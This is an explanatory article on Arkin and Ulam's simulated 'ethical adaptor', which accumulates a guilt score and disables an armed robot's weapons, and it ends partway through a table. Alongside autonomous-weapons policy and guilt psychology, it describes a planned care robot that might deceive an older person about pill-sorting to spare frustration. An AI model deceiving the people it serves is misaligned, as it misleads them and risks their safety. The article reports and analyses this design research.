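# Artificial guilt as a restraint on armed robots

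## What was the guilt mechanism for, and where does it sit in the robot?

The ethical adaptor is a prototype software component for armed robots. It stores a number labelled "guilt" and switches off the robot's weapons, one class at a time, as the number grows. The number rises when an attack does more harm than the robot had forecast, or when people criticise the robot's conduct. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Patrick Ulam, a graduate student in his laboratory, built the adaptor in 2009 and ran it only in simulation. They did not use the label to mean that the robot feels anything.

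Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012) describes a simulated mission in which an unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones, where it has orders to attack enemy fighters. It carries precision-guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. In the first zone it finds an enemy unit, predicts that a bomb will cause no civilian casualties or excessive damage to buildings, and drops one. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot detects a badly damaged civilian building nearby. The adaptor raises the guilt variable past the limit for bombs and switches off that class of weapon. The robot continues its patrol with the missiles and the gun. All the numbers in the scenario are arbitrary, and the paper presents it only as a proof of concept.

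### Lethal autonomous weapon systems

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack a target without a human starting or confirming the attack. Arkin adopts a similar definition in a chapter for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017), and warns there that philosophers and roboticists mean different things by "autonomy". Philosophers take it to imply free will and moral agency, which no robot has, while roboticists mean that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed beforehand. A commander still defines the mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, contains a similar definition, though states have not agreed on one. Weapons with some of this autonomy already exist, and Arkin's examples include cruise missiles, mines and the close-in guns that defend ships. He also cites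 a count of at least 30 nations that have or are developing systems in which a human remains in charge but does not directly supervise the use of force.

According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon's main rule on them, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and requires human judgment over the use of force. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own, according to a separate Congressional Research Service note (2026). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's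 twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Internationally, states have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties ended a conference on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that support binding rules or are open to negotiating them.

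### The hypothesis and the Army project

Arkin's work on armed robots began from the hypothesis that autonomous systems could eventually behave more humanely in war than human soldiers do. The fullest defence of this hypothesis, Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It may one day have better sensors than a soldier's eyes and ears, and it can combine information from more sources in the time available than a soldier can. Its designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgment. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin cites as a partial cause of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report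 violations by anyone in the team, and soldiers who know this might commit fewer.

For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relies mainly on a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and Marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, defined as hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines thought that noncombatants were owed dignity and respect, and only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent one. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

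These figures support Arkin's claim that there is room for improvement, but they are not evidence about robots, and Arkin concedes that it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed. Most of them also concern deliberate misconduct, or tolerance of it, whereas the adaptor deals with an attack that the robot had classified as permissible and that turned out worse than forecast. A robot without anger can still misjudge how far a blast will reach. So even if Arkin is right about anger and revenge, the case for a guilt mechanism depends on how often such forecasts fail and whether taking weapons away afterwards helps.

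The US Army Research Office funded the project. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report, describes three years of work. The project surveyed opinion on lethal robots and sought to build an "artificial conscience", software that confines a robot's use of force to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow. The laws of war are international, such as the Geneva Conventions, while rules of engagement are a military's own instructions on when its forces may fire. The contract covered only a tenth of Arkin's time, half the time of each of three graduate students, including Ulam, and part of one undergraduate's.

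The survey closed in October 2007. About 56% of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in either open warfare or covert operations. Guilt was considered beneficial in a military robot by 49% and sympathy by 59%, while 75% opposed anger. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, and only 11% of participants were women, so the results are a poor guide to public opinion.

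The laboratory wrote its prototypes in MissionLab, its own software for planning and simulating robot missions. The guilt mechanism was the last stage on the project's list. Arkin writes in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that its purpose was to change the robot's behaviour so that the kind of event that had caused the guilt would happen less often.

### The four ethical components

Arkin's design starts from a common type of robot controller, which pairs a planning layer with a faster layer that reacts directly to the sensors. To this it adds four ethical components. In the order in which they come into play, they are:

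- The responsibility advisor, which works mainly before the mission. It displays every rule that would oblige the robot to use lethal force, and the operator has to accept them one by one through a checkbox before authorising deployment. It also requires a human to accept responsibility for any later override.
- Ethical behavioural control, which builds ethical limits into the robot's ordinary behaviours, so that the actions it proposes should be acceptable to begin with.
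- The ethical governor, which checks a proposed lethal action against coded rules before the robot carries it out.
- The ethical adaptor, which reacts after the action, once there is an estimate of the harm.

The final report lists prototypes of the advisor, the governor and the adaptor, but none of ethical behavioural control. In the governor's tests, the underlying controller proposed attacking every enemy target it had identified, so all the restraint came from the governor.

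Arkin named the governor after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. Before the robot can attack, the target must be identified with sufficient certainty. The governor then checks the proposed attack against a set of prohibitions and blocks it if it violates any of them. If it violates none, the governor checks for an obligation, a rule for this particular mission that requires the robot to engage such a target, because in this design permission alone is not a sufficient reason to kill. In one test, which Arkin and colleagues modelled loosely on a real event, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack, but one of the prohibitions covers targets close to cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counts as one. The governor therefore suppresses the attack and gives the human commander the reason.

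An attack that passes these tests must also be proportionate, meaning that the damage it does should not be excessive relative to the end that justifies it. This principle permits some unintended harm to civilians, even if the attacker foresees it. The robot weighs that harm against military necessity, which in this architecture means how much destroying the target matters to the mission. The design allows more collateral damage for more important targets.

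A part of the governor called the collateral damage estimator does the weighing. It searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with as little collateral damage as possible. The robot fires if the estimator finds a proportionate combination and holds fire if it doesn't. After a strike, the adaptor evaluates the result against the estimator's forecast.

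The governor could not have protected the two noncombatants in the helicopter scenario. It can act only on the information and predictions available before an attack, and the prediction was that no civilians would be hurt. After firing, the robot carries out a battle damage assessment, which estimates what the attack destroyed and whom it hurt, using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. The adaptor compares this assessment with the prediction. If the harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the guilt variable increases by an amount that depends on the casualties, the damage and the importance of the mission.

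A high enough level of guilt disables all of the robot's weapons. The robot can still stay in the field for reconnaissance, but it may not use force again until people have examined the mission after it ends (an after-action review). An operator can lift the restriction sooner by explicitly taking responsibility for that decision.

In the design, what people learn from the review could also become new prohibitions for the governor, so that the robot would begin its next mission under stricter rules. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, call the adaptor the only adaptive part of the ethical architecture. They insist that any such change be open to inspection, that it never happen during a mission, and that the operator be told about it before the next one. In 2012, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote that this part remained to be implemented. The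 working prototype could take weapons away for the rest of a mission, but it could not learn from the mistake that led to their removal.

### The assumption about civilians

All of this assumes that the robot can tell combatants from civilians and reliably estimate how certain it is. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner acknowledge this assumption and say that such discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to eventually do it better than people because of faster processing, more kinds of sensors and data shared across a network. A robot in doubt could also move to get a better look instead of shooting. In the UN chapter of 2017, Arkin still thought that this kind of ethical autonomy was likely a decade or two away from the battlefield.

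The adaptor does not protect against a failure of this assumption, because it depends on the same judgment. If the robot mistakes a group of farmers for fighters, the governor treats them as a legitimate target and the estimator forecasts no civilian deaths. If the damage assessment relies on the robot's own classification, it also counts none. The result then matches the forecast, so the guilt variable does not change. Only information from outside the robot could correct the count, as in the helicopter scenario, where ground forces happened to be close enough to find the dead.

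## Why choose guilt among the moral emotions?

Arkin considered remorse, compassion and shame before settling on guilt, according to a *New York Times Magazine* item by Dara Kerr quoted in *Guilty Robots make it into the NYT Magazine's Year in Ideas* (Wallach and Allen, 2009). Guilt appealed to him because it can involve condemning a specific behaviour and can lead to constructive change. He took both ideas from psychologists who study guilt in people, so the choice depends partly on whether their findings are right and whether they apply to robots.

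### Haidt's four families

The list of candidates came from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, defines a moral emotion as one that concerns the interests or welfare of society, or at least of people other than the person who has it. Two features make an emotion more or less moral on this account. One is how easily events that do not touch the person directly can trigger it. The other is how far the actions it motivates benefit others or uphold the social order. Haidt sorts the main moral emotions into four families:

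- other-condemning: contempt, anger and disgust
- self-conscious: shame, embarrassment and guilt
- other-suffering: compassion
- other-praising: gratitude and elevation (the uplift people feel at someone else's good deed)

He counts elevation, compassion, anger and guilt as the most typical moral emotions, though he calls his placement of them highly speculative.

Arkin and colleagues chose the self-conscious family because they were most concerned with emotions directed at the agent itself. They give little further argument, but the choice fits the adaptor's job, which is to respond to what the robot did. Anger and contempt respond to what other people have done, and gratitude does not limit anyone's use of force.

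The design also faintly parallels Haidt's explanation of why people have self-conscious emotions. He suggests that once people began to react to wrongdoing with contempt, anger and disgust, individuals benefited from watching their own conduct so as not to provoke these reactions. The adaptor raises the guilt variable when operators or other friendly personnel criticise the robot, but the design makes no provision for criticism from the civilians the robot has harmed.

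### Guilt and shame

The same wrong can cause both shame and guilt, and English speakers often confuse them. *When style meets strategy*, a psychological study of how people regulate the two emotions, summarizes the usual distinction as "I am a bad person" for shame and "I did something bad" for guilt. Shame brings a painful urge to hide or withdraw, which Haidt notes can lead to suicide. Guilt leaves the rest of the self intact, so the person can still do something about the act.

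Arkin and colleagues rely on this distinction when they describe guilt as an opportunity to reconsider an action and its consequences. Guilt also suits a control program, because the program can use a judgment that one bomb strike went wrong to determine what to restrict, whereas a judgment that the whole robot is bad leaves little to do except switch it off.

The prototype only partly preserves the distinction. The guilt variable is a running total, so it doesn't identify which attack raised it. The adaptor also removes weapons in order of destructive power, regardless of which one did the harm, so a robot whose chain gun killed bystanders could lose its bombs and keep the gun.

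The single act is also not always the right thing to condemn. A soldier's misjudgment may be limited to one bad moment, but a robot's wrong forecast may come from an estimator that will make the same error tomorrow, and every other robot of that type may carry the same software. The fault then lies in the robot itself, so something closer to shame would be more accurate than guilt.

### Does guilt make people behave better?

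Arkin and colleagues support the claim that guilt produces constructive change by citing *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior*, a 2007 review by the psychologists June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Debra Mashek. Tangney and Stuewig later tested the idea with Martinez in *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), a study of 476 jail inmates. Shortly after the inmates arrived in jail, the researchers measured how prone they were to guilt, shame and blaming others. They interviewed 332 of them one year after release and obtained official arrest records for 446. The more guilt-prone inmates were less likely to reoffend during that year. Shame-proneness did not directly predict reoffending in the same way. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame others more, which was associated with more reoffending, but once the researchers accounted for blame, shame-proneness was associated with less reoffending.

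The result supports Arkin's preference for guilt, but it concerns guilt-proneness, which is a lasting trait, while the adaptor imitates a single episode of guilt after a single event. Guilt-prone people may stay out of trouble because they expect to feel guilty, or because they have felt guilty before. Researchers cannot separate these two effects by studying traits, and the adaptor imitates only the effect of guilt already felt.

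Experiments on single episodes are closer to what Arkin needed. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* describes one in which participants could give another person tokens as compensation. Both guilt and shame predicted how many tokens they gave, with coefficients of 0.22 for guilt and 0.10 for shame, a statistically significant difference. Participants reported about equal amounts of the two emotions, so a higher level of guilt does not explain the difference. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, a review of children's emotions, describes a similar result in toddlers who broke an experimenter's "favourite" toy. Those who tried to mend it and confessed later helped the experimenter more often and faster in an unrelated task.

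Other psychologists think the contrast between guilt and shame is overstated. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective on Guilt* cites studies in which people who felt shame on behalf of their group also wanted to make reparations, and others in which shame made individuals more generous when it was relevant to their current goal. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* adds that guilt leads to amends only if people consciously accept responsibility. Many protect themselves by denying that they meant any harm, playing down the damage or deciding that the victim deserved it. Some who accept responsibility punish themselves instead of making amends.

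Artificial guilt could work better than human guilt in one respect, because a robot has no self-image to protect. Its guilt level rises when it receives a damage report, and it cannot explain the increase away. But its response looks more like self-punishment than amends. The robot gives up a weapon, which may spare somebody later but doesn't help the people it has already hurt.

According to Haidt, guilt occurs overwhelmingly in close relationships and is strongest when the harm also threatens the bond with the victim. People can feel guilty about hurting strangers, but less often and less intensely. The adaptor is meant to respond to harm to strangers, many of them on the enemy's side, and human guilt is least dependable in such cases. The adaptor's designers can avoid this bias by giving strangers as much weight in the calculation as they like. But the more they correct human guilt in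 this way, the less they can rely on findings about human guilt to predict how the adaptor will perform.

### Withdrawal first, then approach

Psychologists had long disagreed about whether guilt works mainly as a punishment or as a motive to help others. In *A Dynamic Model of Guilt*, Amodio, Devine and Harmon-Jones (2007) proposed that it works as both. Guilt first makes a person hold back, then motivates them to act when a chance to make amends appears.

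In one experiment on guilt, white volunteers looked at faces of several races while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers then gave them false feedback that they had reacted negatively to Black faces. The volunteers reported more guilt, and the balance of activity between their left and right frontal cortex shifted in a way that indicates less motivation to approach things. Next, the researchers offered them a chance to do something to reduce prejudice. Volunteers who felt guiltier showed more interest in it, and this interest went with a shift back towards approach. The psychologist Jeremy Dean points out that the result may apply only to prejudice (Dean, in *What is Guilt For?*), so it is a weak basis for predictions about other kinds of harm.

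As Arkin and colleagues describe the model, a person who has wronged someone wants less contact with them until there is a chance to make amends, and then wants more. They judged most existing models of guilt unsuitable for their purpose and built the adaptor on a different one, by Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, which already included a guilt threshold. The adaptor's behaviour still matches the first half of Amodio's sequence, because it makes the robot hold back, but nothing the robot does afterwards can restore the weapons.

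Arkin's adaptor omits the half of the model in which guilt produces constructive change, and there is a good case for omitting it. If a robot could regain the use of its bombs by calling an ambulance, it could get around its own restraint, and someone would have to decide how many good deeds make up for a death. Arkin's design leaves that decision to an operator or to the after-action review. But guilt's capacity to produce constructive change was one of Arkin's two reasons for choosing it.

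### Emotions in Arkin's earlier robots

The missing half may come partly from how Arkin had used emotions before. In *Moving Up the Food Chain*, a survey of his laboratory's work on motivation and emotion in robots, he asks what emotions could enable a robot to do that an unemotional robot could not, and sets aside the question of what emotions really are. In his working definition, emotions adjust behaviour that is already under way and help the agent survive, but they do not set abstract goals. Motivation is a wider category that can also lead to new goals, at least in humans.

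A six-legged robot modelled on the praying mantis shows how this works. It treated green objects as predators, purple ones as mates, tall orange ones as hiding places and other orange ones as prey. It stored three numbers, for hunger, sex drive and fear. Hunger and sex drive rose steadily, hunger twice as fast, and each returned to zero when the robot reached the prey or mate it was looking for. Fear jumped from zero to a high preset value when a predator came into view, and dropped back to zero when the predator disappeared. These numbers set the strength of behaviours the robot already had. It moved towards prey when hungry, ignored it when sated, and kept still when frightened.

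Another robot had a "comfort" variable based on John Bowlby's theory of how infants become attached to their mothers. The robot's attraction to a chosen object, in one experiment a tree, was the product of a maximum strength, the quality of the bond, a distance factor and a comfort factor. The less comfortable the robot was, the closer it stayed to the tree while exploring. Arkin also worked with Sony on AIBO, a robot dog with six emotional states, including anger and fear, that affected which behaviour it selected. One aim was to help owners bond with the robot.

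Like these devices, the guilt variable only changes which of the robot's existing behaviours are available. It lasts for the whole mission, unlike the mantis robot's fear, which disappeared when the predator did. In TAME (traits, attitudes, moods and emotions), a later model from Arkin's laboratory, emotions are intense and brief, while moods are weaker and last longer. The guilt variable fits neither description well, because a particular event triggers it, as with an emotion, but it does not fade.

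Making amends requires a new goal, such as finding medical help for the injured. Under Arkin's definition, new goals come from motivation and planning, not from emotion. A guilt variable based on that definition can restrict or redirect what the robot is already doing, but it will not make the robot start helping the injured.

### Why guilt but not fear or anger?

Arkin's case for armed robots relies in part on leaving out emotions that cloud soldiers' judgment, such as fear and anger. He then adds guilt. This selection mostly follows from his view of what emotions are for, though it can look like picking only the convenient ones. In *Moving Up the Food Chain* he says emotions can help a robot survive and help people interact with it. The mantis robot needed fear to survive, while AIBO expressed anger as part of its interaction with people. A robot that need not protect itself has little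 use for fear, and one that patrols a kill zone does not need emotions that make it appealing to an owner.

Anger is harder to dismiss on moral grounds. Haidt calls it perhaps the most underappreciated moral emotion. He cites an 1898 study in which the psychologist Stanley Hall collected accounts of anger from more than 2,000 people. Even when the cause was simple frustration, they generally thought that somebody had done something they had no right to do. Anger can also move people to demand justice for victims they have no connection with. Arkin wants robots to report violations by the soldiers around them, and when someone in a human team speaks up about such violations, they often do so out of anger.

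Arkin could reply that a rule can make the robot report violations without the desire for revenge that comes with anger. That is reasonable, but a rule could also switch off weapons after a bad forecast without any mention of guilt or other emotions. His selection is therefore consistent only if he uses emotions as a source of ideas for useful control rules and then judges each rule by its effects. Whether a number the robot doesn't feel should be called guilt is a separate question.

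### What the adaptor copies

According to Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt*, expecting to feel guilty can discourage people from harming others, and feeling guilty can encourage them to learn from mistakes and make amends. The table compares these and related functions with what the adaptor does.

| Function of guilt in people | In the ethical adaptor |
|---|---|
| Anticipation: expecting guilt deters the act | Absent. The governor forecasts damage, but not guilt |
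| Self-evaluation: judging one's own act as wrong | Partial. The adaptor checks whether the damage exceeded the forecast |
| Inhibition: holding back after the act | Present. The robot loses classes of weapons |
| Apology or confession | Absent |
| Repair: helping the victim | Absent |
| Learning: avoiding the same mistake later | Designed, through new prohibitions after the review, but not in the 2012 prototype |
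| Fading after amends | Absent. Only an operator override or a review lifts the restriction |

The robot's self-evaluation captures only part of human guilt, because people can also feel guilty about harm they expected. Arkin and colleagues wanted guilt to result only from unintentional effects, so the robot's own assessment responds when its forecast is wrong. If the robot correctly predicts civilian deaths that the governor accepts as proportionate, comparing the forecast with the outcome adds no guilt, though human critics could still raise the guilt value.

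The prototype fully copies only one function of guilt, inhibition, which is among the less distinctive parts of guilt. Other emotions, such as shame and fear of punishment, also make people hold back and would also have led a robot to stop using bombs. The findings that favour guilt over shame concern compensation and reoffending. Arkin's choice of guilt therefore makes more sense for the complete design, which includes a learning stage, than for the part his laboratory built.

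### The case of compassion

Compassion is the strongest candidate for an armed robot among the emotions Arkin left out. Haidt ranks it among the most typical moral emotions. In Arkin's own opinion survey, more respondents thought sympathy would be beneficial in a military robot than thought guilt would be. Arkin and colleagues concede that some people may consider the absence of compassion a serious deficit.

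The researchers chose guilt over compassion for two reasons. Psychologists had produced few models of compassion that a programmer could work from. The researchers also argued that the robot already exhibits compassion, because much of it is written into the laws of war. A robot that obeys these laws spares civilians, the wounded, other noncombatants, civilian property and the environment.

The obvious objection is that obeying a rule is not compassion, because compassion responds to a person's suffering and the governor responds to the category that person falls into. An exhausted, terrified enemy soldier who is not wounded and has not surrendered is still a lawful target. A human soldier might pity him and let him go, but the governor would allow the robot to attack him if the mission's rules required it and the attack was proportionate. After an attack, the governor's procedure does instruct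 friendly forces to take a wounded enemy prisoner, but the adaptor has no equivalent for an injured civilian.

Arkin's position is stronger as a claim about reliability. Haidt notes that people may feel sympathy most strongly for their own kin and that contempt weakens compassion, and war gives soldiers many occasions to feel contempt. A rule protects everyone it covers, regardless of how anyone feels about them. So legal constraints may well protect civilians better than a soldier's compassion would, even though they cannot make the robot kinder than the law requires. Arkin and colleagues also say they hope to represent compassion more directly in later versions of the adaptor, which would be unnecessary if obeying the law already supplied it.

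Leaving out compassion may also weaken guilt. Vaish (2018), a psychologist, points out that people who have caused harm may help the victim because they feel sympathy, whether or not they realise they were responsible, or because they recognise that they caused the harm and want to fix it, even without sympathy. Researchers need controlled experiments to tell these motives apart. The adaptor has only the recognition that the robot caused harm. To the extent that guilty people behave well out of sympathy, findings about them are weak evidence about a machine that has none.

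A robot that responded to suffering would need abilities that the adaptor lacks. Balkenius, Canamero and colleagues (2016) describe some of these in *Outline of a sensory motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents*. Their robot would have to recognise other agents' emotional reactions, learn by watching how others interact, and work out from how people and objects move which of them caused what. Because such a robot would learn its restraint from the people around it, that restraint would be harder to inspect than a list of prohibitions.

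### From weapons to care

Arkin intended from early on to extend moral emotions beyond the battlefield. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he proposes adding compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse to robots that look after children or old people. He also acknowledges a danger in artificial emotions of any kind, because they are designed to encourage people to become attached to machines and may detach them from reality.

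The first of these projects concerned Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face into a mask. Family members and doctors may then misread a patient as cold, apathetic or incompetent. *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, by Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, describes plans for a robot that would be present with patient and caregiver and help them understand each other. It could warn a doctor against a hasty first impression, or report how the patient's mood had changed over time. It might also prompt the doctor to ask what the patient had found satisfying in the past week, because patients in an earlier study communicated and engaged more positively when interviewers asked this kind of question than when they asked about problems.

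The researchers reused the guilt formula to calculate the robot's empathy. They kept its structure but changed what its terms stood for, so that the need for an empathic response scaled empathy as the importance of a military mission had scaled guilt. Instead of disabling weapons, the result affected the robot's speech, gestures and distance from people. This let them model empathy despite the shortage of models that had kept compassion out of the armed robot. But a model of how guilty people feel after doing wrong is not evidence about how empathy works, and the researchers call their version a first approximation. Their paper sets out the project's aims and methods and reports no trial with patients.

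A later project, which the US National Science Foundation also funded, gave moral emotions a larger role. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (the initials stand for human-robot interaction), start from the fact that ethical theories can recommend different actions in the same situation. They considered three:

- utilitarianism, which looks for the greatest overall good
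- Immanuel Kant's theory, with its absolute duties
- W. D. Ross's theory, in which a more important duty can override a lesser one

The proposed robot would get a recommendation from each theory and choose which to follow based partly on the emotional state of the people involved, or on a simulated emotional state of its own.

The researchers picked two situations in which honesty conflicts with other aims. In one, a robot plays a game with a child and may lose on purpose, depending on how the child seems to feel. In the other, it helps an older person practise sorting pills and may deceive them to reduce their frustration, at some risk to safety. The robot would draw on a library of earlier cases. To build it, the researchers planned to ask 100 to 200 members of the public what they would do in each situation, and to ask ethics experts what the right action would be under each of the three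 theories. In 2019 they were developing test systems on three humanoid robots, Pepper, Nao and Milo, and had not yet run the surveys.

Using emotion is riskier in this plan than in the adaptor. The adaptor's guilt variable can only make an armed robot less destructive, so if it rises by mistake, the robot loses a weapon it could safely have kept. In this plan, an emotional state determines which ethical theory the robot applies, so a mistaken reading could lead it to deceive someone it should have told the truth. The project also aims to reduce the guilt, shame and frustration that people may feel while dealing with a robot, whereas the adaptor was built to increase the robot's own guilt.

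## How does the robot compute guilt and lose its weapons?

Arkin and Ulam presented the prototype in *An ethical adaptor* (2009) at a robotics symposium in Daejeon, South Korea, and their 2012 paper with Wagner sets out the algorithm. The adaptor has to determine when the robot should accrue guilt, how much, and how this should change what the robot does. The formula for the amount comes from psychology, though the researchers changed what almost every term in it stands for.

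### When the adaptor adds guilt

The adaptor's self-assessment after an attack compares forecast and outcome separately for noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and structural damage to civilian property. It adds guilt whenever, for damage of type i,

dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

Here dᵢ is the damage the robot observed, d̂ᵢ is the damage it forecast, and tᵢ is a tolerance for that type of damage. Arkin and colleagues give the example of a tolerance of zero for noncombatant casualties, so that a single casualty beyond the forecast increases guilt. With a tolerance of two, the robot could kill two more noncombatants than it had forecast without increasing the guilt variable.

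The test can only raise the robot's guilt. If the robot forecasts five deaths and kills two people, its guilt stays the same.

In Arkin and colleagues' general description, guilt should follow any suspected violation of the robot's coded rules, but the prototype's self-assessment only compares the damage with the forecast. If the robot fires at fighters beside a shrine that is missing from its map, and the damage matches the forecast, the comparison adds no guilt even though the attack broke a rule.

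Only human criticism could then raise the guilt variable. Arkin and colleagues do not describe how the robot turns a complaint into a number, or whether a mild complaint raises the variable less than a severe one.

### The psychological model behind the formula

Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, psychologists at the University of Leuven in Belgium, wanted to know what feeling guilty consists of. Their paper is the first chapter of Smits's doctoral dissertation. Smits (2003), in *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses*, uses a type of statistical model familiar from educational testing. In an exam, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Smits and De Boeck replaced these with a person's threshold for guilt and a situation's power to induce it:

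logit(Pᵢⱼ) = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i feels guilty in situation j. Its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], which converts the probability into a number that can take any value. βⱼ is the situation's power to induce guilt, and θᵢ is the person's threshold, so people who feel guilty easily have a low θ. When β and θ are equal, the logit is zero and the person has an even chance of feeling guilty. The weight aⱼ determines how sharply the probability changes as the difference between β and θ changes. When a is small, whether the person feels guilty depends less on this difference and more on chance, or on something particular to that person in that situation.

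A second equation builds the guilt-inducing power out of parts:

βⱼ = Σₖ σₖβⱼₖ + τ

Each βⱼₖ is the situation's power to produce one component of guilt, such as worry. The weight σₖ measures how much that component matters to guilt as a whole, and the constant τ adjusts the scale.

Smits and De Boeck drew five candidate components of guilt from earlier research: responsibility for the act, the violation of a norm, a negative judgment of what one did, worrying about it, and wanting to make up for it. They then asked 46 students aged 17 to 19 to describe situations in which they had felt guilty, and chose ten ordinary ones, such as ending a relationship with someone who turns out to have taken it seriously, or losing a friend's jacket at a party.

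Twelve judges rated the situations for the first three components. The judges mostly agreed about responsibility, so the researchers treated it as part of the situation rather than part of the feeling and left it out. They also left out negative self-evaluation, because its ratings correlated at 0.98 with those for norm violation, too closely for the model to separate the two.

For the main study, 268 students of the same age imagined themselves in each of the ten situations. They answered whether they would feel that they had violated a moral, religious or personal code, whether they would worry about it, whether they would want to make up for it, and whether they would feel guilty. The researchers reduced the four possible answers to each question to yes or no. Worrying had the largest weight, 0.591, followed by wanting to make amends at 0.300 and norm violation at 0.245. The constant τ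 was −0.082.

Smits works through the break-up as an example. Its power to induce a sense of norm violation was −0.245, its power to induce worry was 0.507, and its power to induce a wish to make amends was 0.089. The guilt-inducing power of the situation is therefore:

(0.245 × −0.245) + (0.591 × 0.507) + (0.300 × 0.089) − 0.082 = 0.184

The weight a for this situation was 2, so a student with a threshold of zero has a logit of 0.368, or about a 59% chance of feeling guilty. The same student would have about a 90% chance after passing on a friend's secret and about a 10% chance after quitting a brass band where they had learned the trumpet for free.

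The model fitted the students' answers well. The guilt-inducing powers calculated from the three components correlated at 0.99 with those estimated directly from the question about guilt. In a later chapter, Smits found no evidence that the components matter more to some people than to others. But Smits and De Boeck warn against generalising strongly from ten situations and such a narrow age range. The students were also reporting what they thought they would feel.

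The situations are also very different from war. Only one involves physical harm. In it, a member of a youth group sees others tamper with a rope slide and says nothing, and the next person falls and passes out. This situation ranked fourth for how much guilt it induced, behind the secret, a hurtful remark to a friend and the lost jacket.

### From a probability to an amount

The adaptor keeps the right-hand side of the first equation and drops the logit:

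Guiltᵢⱼ = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

The result is now an amount of guilt rather than the chance that someone feels guilty, and the adaptor adds this amount to the guilt variable. The rest of the equation looks the same, but its terms have new meanings.

| Term | In the student study | In the ethical adaptor |
|---|---|---|
| i | A student | A robot |
| j | An imagined everyday situation | A guilt-inducing event, usually the result of firing a weapon |
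| θᵢ | The student's guilt threshold | A number set for the robot at the start of the mission |
| βⱼₖ | The situation's power to induce one component of guilt, estimated from answers | An amount of harm, such as a number of casualties |
| σₖ | The importance of that component, estimated from answers | A weight from zero to infinity, chosen by the designer |
| aⱼ | How sharply the probability depends on β − θ | A factor from 0 to 1, lower for more important missions |
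| τ | A constant that adjusts the scale | Operator input |

Arkin and colleagues mention worry and the urge to make restitution when they explain why the model was useful, but the adaptor has no variable for either and uses casualties and damaged buildings instead. The student study is therefore no evidence for the adaptor's weights. Arkin and Ulam borrowed only the form of the calculation, which weighs several factors, adds them up, subtracts a threshold and scales the result.

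Dropping the logit also changes what zero means. When the difference between β and θ is zero, a student has an even chance of feeling guilty, but the robot has no guilt. If a student's threshold is higher than the situation's guilt-inducing power, the student has a less than even chance of feeling guilty. In the same case, the adaptor's formula produces a negative number, and adding it would lower the guilt variable after a harmful attack. Arkin and colleagues say that the variable only rises during a mission unless an operator intervenes, so a working program has to replace negative results with zero, a step the published formula does not include.

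The adaptor's formula subtracts θ from the score of each event. If θ is 10, an event that scores 8 adds nothing, even if it happens ten times in a row. A single event that scores 80 adds 70 before scaling.

θ therefore does a different job from the guilt thresholds that switch off weapons. Those apply to the total, while θ reduces what each event contributes to it.

The student model also has no memory. Each prediction concerns one person in one situation, and the probability can never go above 100%. The adaptor adds each new amount to a stored total, and the formula sets no upper limit on that total. The running total, which eventually disarms the robot, does not come from Smits and De Boeck.

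The role of τ is the least clear. Arkin and colleagues say only that it comes from operator input, so it is presumably where human criticism enters the calculation. If so, the formula also discounts criticism on important missions, because the factor a multiplies everything inside the brackets. If an operator entered a complaint as 40 points, it would add 30 on a mission of medium importance and 20 on one of high importance.

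### The four components and their weights

The prototype calculates β from four components. In the helicopter scenario, the first bomb strike killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a civilian building. The table gives each component's weight and its value after that strike.

| Component | Weight | Value after the first strike | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
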